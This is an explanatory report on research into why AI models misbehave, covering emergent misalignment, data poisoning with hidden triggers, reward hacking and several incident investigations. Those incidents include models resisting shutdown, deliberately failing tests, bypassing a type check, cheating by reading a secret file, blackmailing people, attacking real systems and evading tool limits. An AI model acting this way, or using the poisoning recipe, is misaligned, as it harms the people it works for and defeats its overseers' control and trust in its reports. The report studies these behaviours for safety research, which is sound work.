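Replacing a team with a coordinator changes several things at once, since the coordinator also has everyone's information. The clinic scenarios partly isolate the effect of scattered information. Sonnet 5's team came within 4 points of its coordinator when each patient gave all the facts in one call, but fell 15 points behind when the facts arrived over several calls. Scattered information therefore caused most of the gap for that model. Opus 5's team was 12 to 14 points behind in both cases. Even when one of its agents had all the facts, the team often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Three added instructions, including a rule that urgent patients must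 get a visit the same day, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above its coordinator's rate without those instructions.

With the shared computing budget, the problem was instead inactivity. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. Adding an agent whose only job was to direct the others improved results at every team size, which fits the idea that no agent had taken responsibility for setting priorities.

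Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes in which teams of personal assistants had failed, including some without any change as a control, because some failed episodes would succeed on a second attempt by luck. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 45.5% of the unchanged reruns and in 47.4% of those where only a leader could complete the order, so a leader did not help. They succeeded in 73.1% when the software blocked an order until the agent placing it had read its messages. In the original runs, someone had nearly always sent the request to that agent, but in about a third to a half of cases the agent had placed the order before the message arrived.

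## Experiments that change the training data or the training environment

Changing a prompt or a team does not change the model's parameters, so it can show what triggers a behaviour but not how training produced the tendency. To study the effect of training, researchers train the same kind of model more than once with different data or rewards and compare the results. Most of these experiments use small models or fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

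### Why data can leave the objective open

If two objectives lead to the same actions in every training example, the data don't favor one over the other. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent by trial and error on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, and it learned to do so reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the right-hand end.

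Moving the coin helps show whether the agent failed because it had the wrong objective or because it lacked skill. An unskilled agent would die or get stuck, but this one still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles on its way to the wrong place. This is goal misgeneralisation, which Langosco and colleagues define as occurring when an agent earns little reward in a new setting and its behaviour is easier to predict by assuming that it pursues some reward than by assuming it pursues none.

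The agent's score can look like partial success and hide the problem, since an agent can pick up a coin simply because it is in the way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a repeat of the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

By the counterfactual test, the training data caused the failure. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But the original data were consistent with both "go right" and "get the coin", and something in the network or the learning algorithm made "go right" easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues saw a similar bias in a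 maze where they had trained an agent to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Training a language model on a narrow task can also have unintended effects on its behavior elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe experiments they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws and no warning about them. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such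 answers. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues then changed the data to find the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Since the insecure code was the same, its flaws alone can't explain the result, and the researchers suggest that the model learned from the apparent intent behind the answers.

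A later experiment weakens this comparison. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. These models gave misaligned answers to 0.6% of the standard questions, but to 7.3% when the prompt resembled the educational requests. The educational framing had therefore made these models misbehave less often on ordinary questions without removing the tendency. When GPT-4.1 was trained on answers it had written itself, rather than on answers from another company's model, the rate was near zero in both cases.

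The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. The same kind of fine-tuning hardly affected weaker models but made about 50% of GPT-4.1's answers misaligned. It also affected a model that had never been trained as an assistant, so the cause is not a peculiarity of assistant training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

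One explanation is that the fine-tuning brings out a character the model had already learned in earlier training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) identified a "toxic persona" pattern in the internal activity of OpenAI's models that strongly controlled the effect. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, which is easier to explain if the bad examples amplified an existing pattern than if they taught the model new values.

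### Training data that improved behaviour beyond the test

Anthropic used similar experiments to investigate why its Claude 4 models had blackmailed people in the 2025 tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude behave well might have rewarded the wrong thing, or another part of its training might have generalised badly. The third possibility was that its safety training might have had gaps, so that the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI.

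Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the tests, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
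| The same, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising, because the AI only advises someone else in this data but has to act for itself in the tests. The content of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate rose to 19%.

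The advice data also improved behaviour outside the three tests, and the model trained on it did better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on scenarios like the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on scenarios close to a test can therefore make the test less useful without removing much of the underlying problem.

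Kutasov and colleagues conclude that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Two results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied mainly to the Claude character. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them specifically about blackmail, also reduced misbehaviour, but it could have done so even if gaps in safety training weren't the original cause. The researchers also argue that the other two explanations are unlikely, because behaviour improved during further training by trial and error. That training used only environments aimed at preventing harm, so the improvement is weak evidence about whether other kinds of training, such as training in coding, had contributed.

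### Poisoned data that needs clean data

Inspecting training examples does not reliably reveal the harmful ones. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a misaligned model could pass on its misalignment through lists of numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training a model on only the suspect dataset can also be misleading.

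In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

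Neither set had any effect alone, so the interaction, calculated as in the deadline example, is 72 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 72 points, which is the whole effect. Extra training does not explain this effect. The model never used German after the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers.

Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the same ambiguity as in CoinRun. In the poisoned data, the number task always appears with the name Michael, just as the coin always appeared at the right-hand end. The model could associate German with either the task or the name, and it associates German with the task because the task is more prominent. Ordinary questions don't involve continuing lists of numbers, so the model never answers them in German. The clean lists contain the task without the name, so the name becomes the better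 predictor of German. Breaking up the coincidence therefore taught the model a hidden trigger, whereas in CoinRun it taught the agent the right objective.

They express this as a simple regression. With *p* poisoned and *n* clean examples, the share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger is

L = 1 ÷ [1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n)]

Here *q* is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, from 0 to 1, and *a* and *c* represent how hard it is to train the model to associate the trait with the task and with the trigger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. Adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) instead would leave L at 0.03. In the experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions also brought the rate of German back to 0%.

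The formula is only a rough account because it can't explain why a second model, Gemma, learned the German habit from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. The researchers also built the data themselves and mostly used two small language models. Still, the experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that a developer can test each dataset separately and then safely combine those that pass. Blame is also hard to assign, since the German disappears if either dataset is removed or if the names are deleted from the prompts.

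### Flawed rewards and the environments around them

When a model is trained by trial and error, a flaw in the reward can teach it behaviour that no one wrote into any example. The best-known case is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the reward without doing what its designers wanted. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking in the kind of environments a company uses to train its products. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) recount in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that the models that learned to exploit the rewards also became misaligned more generally, both in safety tests and in realistic agent tasks. They add that it is hard to know how far the result applies to other models, because the models studied were proprietary and the published training details were limited.

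Inoculation prompting was one of the remedies that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues. During training, the developer's instructions ask for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with being asked and doesn't do it otherwise. Clarke and colleagues found a possible side effect, which is that the prompt protects ordinary use but becomes a trigger for misaligned answers itself. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking that included such a prompt, and the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When four fifths of the examples were instead clean answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but was only 4.5% under the ordinary one.

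Eshuijs and colleagues also tested how a model's properties combine with the design of the training environment. In their experiments, 11 open models learned by trial and error with simulated users, half of whom gave high ratings to responses that pleased them in the short term, even harmful ones. Larger models learned to exploit these users less in an environment where the model played a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more in environments for general advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72).

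To explain the reversal, the researchers made the advice environment more like the therapy one, step by step. Describing the chatbot as a therapist alone removed the link between model size and exploitation. Stating the users' vulnerabilities openly and removing differences in how the two kinds of user wrote brought the correlations close to those in the therapy environment. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit signs that caution is needed, but they are also better at detecting that a user wants approval.

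The study's full title suggests that the effect of safety training can also change direction, but the experiments don't establish this. The researchers isolated the effect only in the therapy environment, by comparing two safety-trained models with versions of the same size that had no safety training. Safety training protected the models there, but its effect in the other environments is unknown. The models' initial behaviour didn't predict the outcome either, since three models that showed no extra exploitation of vulnerable users before training in the therapy environment differed substantially by the end.

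*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a theoretical example in which the same small error in a reward can be harmless in one environment and severe in another. The error is to reward a step towards a goal as if the step were valuable in itself. This is a form of goal misspecification, like using the cost of health care as the label for need. Developers can easily make this error when they infer a reward from people's choices, because people often choose things for what they lead to. For example, someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy.

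Their example has three states: a waiting state with reward 0, a preparatory state with reward −1 and a goal state with a large reward M. Each time the agent tries to leave the waiting state, it succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches the preparatory state, where it can stay or go on to the goal. After the goal, it returns to the waiting state.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1%. A full cycle takes 102 moves on average, 100 of them spent waiting, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 per move. Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the preparatory step a reward of 2. A full cycle then earns 102 under the mistaken reward, or 1 per move, but staying at the preparatory step earns 2 per move. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per move, the worst possible result. If the agent could always leave the waiting state on the first attempt, a cycle would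 take three moves and earn 34 per move under the mistaken reward, so the agent would keep going to the goal and the error would do no harm.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst outcome in their example when M is large enough and ε small enough. They suggest that an environment is dangerous when the agent can't visit the most valuable states often but can keep returning to states that are useful only as a means. They haven't proved this in general, and other environments might be dangerous for other reasons. Some real cases do fit the description. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and one agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

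### Estimating the influence of training examples

Retraining a large model once for each suspect example would be far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model instead. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the usual formula, which in simplified notation is

influence = g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(example)

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. Each *g* is a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss on that text, and *H* describes how the gradients change as the parameters change. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives an estimate of how much worse the model would predict the output if it had been trained without the example.

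A model with one parameter, which predicts the average of its training numbers, shows how the influence method approximates retraining. If the numbers are 2, 4 and 9, the model predicts 5. Retraining without the 9 would lower the prediction by 2, to 3, while the influence method estimates a fall of (9 − 5) ÷ 3 = 1.33. With thousands of numbers, the two results would be almost equal.

The formula's errors are more serious for neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens, and nobody can compute *H* exactly for a large model. Even an exact answer may not be very informative, because retraining gives somewhat different results each time and many examples may matter only as a group. Removing one of the 5,000 poisoned lists in the German experiment would presumably change nothing, since a few hundred were enough. *Where Did It Go Wrong?*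 (2025) adds that the effect of one example is spread so thinly over a large model's parameters that it is hard to separate from noise, and proposes tracing the model's internal representations instead.

Researchers earlier tested whether the documents estimated to be most influential for a factual answer supported that fact. In work that Sindlinger and colleagues review, supporting documents appeared among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases, and another study found that keyword search retrieved them better. The estimates could still be right, because a model may learn an answer partly from documents that don't state it.

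Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence estimates against retraining. They trained small language models with and without all the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, to verify that the model had learned it from those sentences. They then tested whether three versions of the influence method identified those sentences. High-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact, and the results varied with the method, the size of the model and what it had learned. Influence estimates are therefore a reasonable way to choose which data to remove in a retraining experiment, but a poor substitute for running one.

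### Comparing a model's internals before and after

Investigators can also compare the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, a technique called model diffing. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into many features, some of which have a recognisable meaning, such as sarcasm or refusal. They then find the features that changed most. To test whether a feature affects the model's behaviour, they steer the model by strengthening or weakening that feature alone.

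Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models that they had fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice. Strengthening one feature, related to requests for an "evil" assistant, made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after the harmful fine-tuning. But only 20% of the features they selected as promising had such an effect, and how much a feature had changed did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour.

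Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, note that features can change during fine-tuning without causing the behaviour under investigation. Their alternative needs only the misbehaving model: they collect good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimate how much each feature contributed to the bad ones. In two case studies, the 100 features this method ranked highest included more that could change the behaviour than the 100 that differed most between models. One feature, associated with provocative language, was the strongest in both cases, although one model gave broadly misaligned answers and the other was too ready to endorse users' beliefs. Steering is still limited as evidence, because a feature that can produce a behaviour when strengthened did not necessarily cause it originally.

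Vetter and colleagues also tried to trace the harmful features back to data. They searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on documents written by people did not reliably make the models misaligned. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a run where about a third of the answers were incoherent. When a language model turned the same material into questions and answers, the rate reached 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents. The subject matter therefore contributed, but only when it was presented as questions and answers. The test can't show where the features first came from, because the models' original training data are secret and the million documents were only a substitute.

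Model diffing may also look more reliable in experiments than it would be in practice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking. It measured how fine-tuning had changed each model's internal activity on the first few words of unrelated web text. An AI investigator that had access to these differences identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, with only five exchanges with the models. One that could only question the models managed 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

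The traces were this clear because every example in the fine-tuning data was about the same thing. The broader training that turns a model into a chatbot left few traces or none. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data made the investigator fail on average in every setting tested, though it sometimes also weakened what the model learned. Commercial models go through long and varied training, so a method that can find the source of a planted fault in a laboratory model may find little in the models people use.

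## Investigating why a model misbehaved in a single incident

A developer who catches a model misbehaving usually starts with the record of one run. The record shows what the model did, but not whether it was confused, careless or knowingly acting against the user. Retraining on different data would be slow and expensive, but the developer can rerun the model from the same starting point with one thing changed.

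*Model Incrimination*, by Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, describes a two-step method for finding out why a model misbehaved. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, to form hypotheses. They then change the prompt or the environment in ways that should have different effects depending on which hypothesis is true. The method aims to explain one behaviour in one situation, whereas large factor experiments use similar changes to measure a model's general tendencies.

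Investigators have no known cause to check their answer against, so they look for agreement between independent tests, which are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason.

### An email to investors

In one of the team's cases, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company based in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client was a government agency that used the company's product to track an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, Kimi added a warning about this to the email, which the researchers call whistleblowing. In other runs, it refused the task or improved the email without adding a warning. A company that lets a model handle confidential files would want to know what triggers the warning, even though many people would approve of it.

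The researchers first replaced the surveillance in the legal review with something mundane, and the warnings stopped completely. Another model, DeepSeek v3.2, never added a warning in the original setting, so the files alone were not enough to cause one. Kimi's chain of thought suggested several reasons, including ethics, the law, the investors' money, the company's interests and the fact that nobody would check an automated workflow. The researchers then weakened these reasons one at a time:

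| Change | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Disclosure would badly damage the company | 64% |
| The company's operations are lawful | 56% |
| Investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| No mention of an automated workflow | 51% |
| Ethical content removed (the product tracks vehicles, not people) | 35% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical content had more than twice the effect of any other single change in the table, and the researchers conclude that ethical concern was the main cause. But the recipient mattered even more. With the legal review unchanged, Kimi added a warning to 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% of those to investors, 29% of those to a reporter, 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords. Switching from investors to landlords lowered the rate by 54 points, compared with 30 for removing the ethical content.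 A model that simply objected to the surveillance would presumably have warned the reporter and the regulator more often, since they could act on it. Kimi seems to have mainly warned people who were about to make a financial decision without knowing the facts.

Some causes had a visible effect only after the researchers had removed stronger ones. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no significant difference in the original setting. The researchers then removed several of the other reasons and tested the country again, with and without a hint in the files that the company was misleading investors:

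| | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Hint that the company misleads investors | 18% | 13% |
| No such hint | 19% | 3% |

Kimi's rate of adding a warning was originally 18%. Changing only the country lowers the rate by 5 percentage points and removing only the hint raises it by 1, but doing both lowers it by 15. The country and the hint are redundant causes, since either one was enough to prompt Kimi to add a warning.

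The researchers also asked Kimi for its reasons, and the answers depended on how they asked. When asked to justify each edit, Kimi mentioned protecting investors in 100% of the runs with a warning, the law in 97% and ethics in 84%. When asked to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first. The ranking agrees better with the experiments, but an investigator without those experiments would not have known which answer to trust.

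### A model that avoided work

The second case is closer to ordinary misbehaviour. The researchers asked a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to add an automatic check to a software library and then save a small change. The check looks for type errors, places where code uses the wrong kind of data. The library already had a great many of these errors, so the check blocked the model's own change. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. It often wrote in its chain of thought that fixing them would be a lot of work.

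If the model was avoiding effort, it should use the workaround less often when there are fewer errors to fix. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the model's rate of using the workaround fell smoothly. If the model had instead misunderstood the task, then when asked about the situation from the outside, it should sometimes have said that the errors ought to stay, but it never did. Both results support the view that the model had a real disposition to choose the easier course.

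The researchers found it harder to establish whether the model knew it was acting against the user's wishes. A model that knew might try to hide what it had done, so they let it choose between a narrow later review, which would miss the shortcut, and a broad one, which would find it. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after doing the work properly.

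This isn't substantial evidence of knowing misconduct, but it doesn't rule it out. The model may not have understood how the choice of review could help it, may have suspected a test, or may have been willing to cut corners but not to hide it. Misalignment in Shah and colleagues' sense therefore remains unproven, but a consistent tendency to skip work users asked for could by itself count as misalignment in Bengio and colleagues' broader sense.

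### Changes that don't do what the investigator intended

A prompt edit can change less than the investigator wanted. In another of the team's cases, DeepSeek R1 took an easy arithmetic test after reading a document that said a score above 50% would lead to retraining instead of release. It deliberately gave wrong answers in 60.5% of runs. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about what the user wanted and often took the document as an instruction to do badly, although the behavior looks like self-protection.

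The researchers added a sentence saying that the aim was to measure the model's full ability, but the model still failed on purpose in 34.9% of runs. Its chain of thought showed that it had read the new sentence and decided that the document overrode it, so the continued failures were not clear evidence of self-protection. More thorough changes to the document reduced the rate to 4.2%. Those changes may also have made the threat less prominent, so they don't completely rule out self-protection, but an investigator who had stopped after the first edit would have underestimated how much confusion explained.

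An edit can also change more than intended. Kimi K2 Thinking had to work out a secret number from unreliable hints, and in 76.8% of runs it cheated by reading the file that contained the number. When the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious evaluation, the rate fell to 56.5%. However, the model also became more likely to interpret the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encourages cheating. The drop therefore probably understates how much the serious framing contributed to the cheating. Investigators need to reread the chain of thought after every change to check that the model understood the change as intended.

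### Why models resisted shutdown

A well-known dispute about a model's motives started with an experiment by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI. In 2025 it gave models a series of simple maths problems and, partway through, warned them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models, most notably OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and kept working, sometimes even when their instructions had told them to allow the shutdown.

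Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, investigated a similar setup, mainly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its chain of thought, the model tried to finish the problems and often wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Its instructions were to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, but they didn't specify which took priority. When the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown did, and explained how to allow it, Gemini and two OpenAI models stopped resisting. They still didn't resist when the researchers added that a newer model would replace the old one. The models also complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted in both cases.

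In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report a much larger set of later Palisade experiments, with over 100,000 trials on thirteen models. They agree that the strength and clarity of the instructions affect the behaviour, but some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time even when explicitly told not to. The models were also less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

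*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how the results varied between models. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, the three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user asked them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of trials when told to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and in 2% when told that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

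Unclear priorities therefore explain the behaviour of GPT-5 and o3 well, but they explain Grok 4's less completely, because it often disregarded an instruction that most people would find clear. The models behaved very differently when given the same wording, so part of the cause must lie in the model. Thorstad considers such results weak evidence that future models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The task involved no serious harm, and one task is a poor basis for a general conclusion.

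Critics of the DeepMind explanation reply that, even if it is correct, a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems is already showing a narrow form of the behaviour they fear. By the logic of instrumental convergence, a model can resist shutdown without valuing its own survival, because the shutdown would interrupt its task. A clear instruction can prevent this in one situation, but developers can't foresee every harmful step that would help a model complete its task.

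Nanda answers that a goal the user has just set differs from a lasting goal that a model carries between situations. The first kind is much easier to control if developers can tell the model in plain language to put safety above the task and the model obeys. The critics doubt that this difference matters so much, because a model could conclude in each new conversation that avoiding shutdown would help with whatever it had been asked to do.

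The two sides mostly agree about what happened in the experiment but disagree about whether plain instructions will keep working as models become better at long tasks. More trials with today's models and maths problems cannot settle that. Researchers would learn more by fine-tuning a model to have a lasting goal and testing whether it resists shutdown when the prompt contains no competing task.

In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests, most models resorted to blackmail even in a version that gave them no explicit goal and described a replacement that shared their priorities. But other parts of the prompt can have a large effect. When Hopman and colleagues removed a sentence that told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

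### Incidents on real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company explained that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions stated that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and the models had regularly written that their targets were simulated. On this account, the setting was at fault and the models made an honest mistake.

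In September, Anthropic revised the explanation after studying the three incidents more closely and finding a fourth. Besides reading the chains of thought, the investigators used resampling. They restarted a model from a chosen point in the incident, often with edited evidence, and measured how often it acted in the same way. The results differed between the models:

| Model | Action | Result of resampling |
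|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, then used login details leaked by a computer that installed it | Clearer signs that the setting was real made little difference |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped on realising they were real | It usually carried on with the attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's | Signs that it lacked authorisation made it attack significantly less often |

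Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but several tests cast doubt on whether this belief explained its misbehaviour. It stopped only when the evidence that the setting was real became unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw each piece of evidence without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

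Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. The company also said its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, because it had based them only on what the models wrote.

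A single transcript can be misleading. The internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns, so stopping may have been luck rather than a sign of good values. Likewise, an alarming action may be one that a model would take only once in a thousand attempts.

The setting still contributed to all the incidents. Anthropic believes none would have happened if the partner's environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits. To see how much the model mattered, the investigators recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. So the harm needed both the open connection and a model inclined to misuse it. Anthropic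 looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the models' training but found no single cause.

Before these findings, investigations of alarming behaviour had usually found a benign explanation, as in the shutdown and arithmetic cases. The July explanation was also benign, but it didn't hold up when Anthropic investigated further, so developers can be wrong to expect a benign explanation even when past cases make that expectation reasonable. Anthropic was investigating its own product both times, and has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate the same incidents.

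In October the company reported further cases from its evaluations and its internal use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
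- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of the tool with which Claude fetches web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic judges that these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

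According to Anthropic's descriptions, both the model and its environment contributed to these cases. Claude worked around restrictions or submitted a form when it should have stopped, which it could do only because it had access to live websites. Anthropic responded by changing the environment, and has restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, according to IANS.

The four kinds of action probably don't have the same explanation. Claude may have sent the police tip because it mistook a live form for part of an exercise, but it almost certainly knew about the limit it used link shorteners to evade. The two-step method offers a way to check. If Claude stops submitting forms once the prompt makes clear that they are real, the tip was probably a mistake. If it still evades the fetch tool's limits after an explicit instruction to respect them, confusion becomes a much less likely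 explanation.

### Automating the investigation

Investigations like these take a great deal of work. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated them with a system called CHIVE, which they developed through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. A second model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
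3. An agent investigates each behaviour with 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's model Gemma made an error in code that generates random numbers. CHIVE attributed the error to the parameter names, which implies that renaming the parameters should prevent it. Under this approach, an explanation is good if it helps people predict what the model will do when the prompt changes.

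CHIVE has produced thousands of explanations, but Karvonen and colleagues expect many to be partly wrong or incomplete because a language model wrote them, and treat only the measured experimental results as facts. *Would this change your answer?* uses "explanation" only for claims about a model's behaviour, not claims about its internal computation or training data. CHIVE can therefore find which words in a prompt trigger an error, but not why training made the model sensitive to them.

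The researchers used these results to test whether tools that read a model's internal activity help explain its behaviour. They gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Agents that could also use one of three such tools did no better than agents with only the transcript. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

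This is a reason to be cautious about the September investigation, in which Anthropic also read Mythos 5's internal activity and found weak signs that the model's statements didn't match its internal state. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive at most. But they note that most of the behaviours CHIVE found were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that the tools might do better with more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader.

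CHIVE's experiments may also make models' accounts of themselves more useful. The researchers trained two models to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour. Both improved, even on a type of test not used in training.

### Limits of reading motives from behaviour

All these methods require investigators to rerun the incident, which is often impossible. Investigators need at least the complete message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. If the model used live websites, those may have changed since. Another language model can imitate the websites' responses, but this difference from the original incident could affect the result.

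The chain of thought is also an incomplete record, because models don't write down everything that influences them. It can mislead both people and software. A new monitor that reads chains of thought missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tested it, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated. If future models reason in a form that people can't read, investigators will lose their main source of hypotheses. A tool that correctly answered every yes-or-no question about a model would not replace the chain of thought, because someone would still have to think of the right question. For example, few people would have guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results because it took the real ones for an attack.

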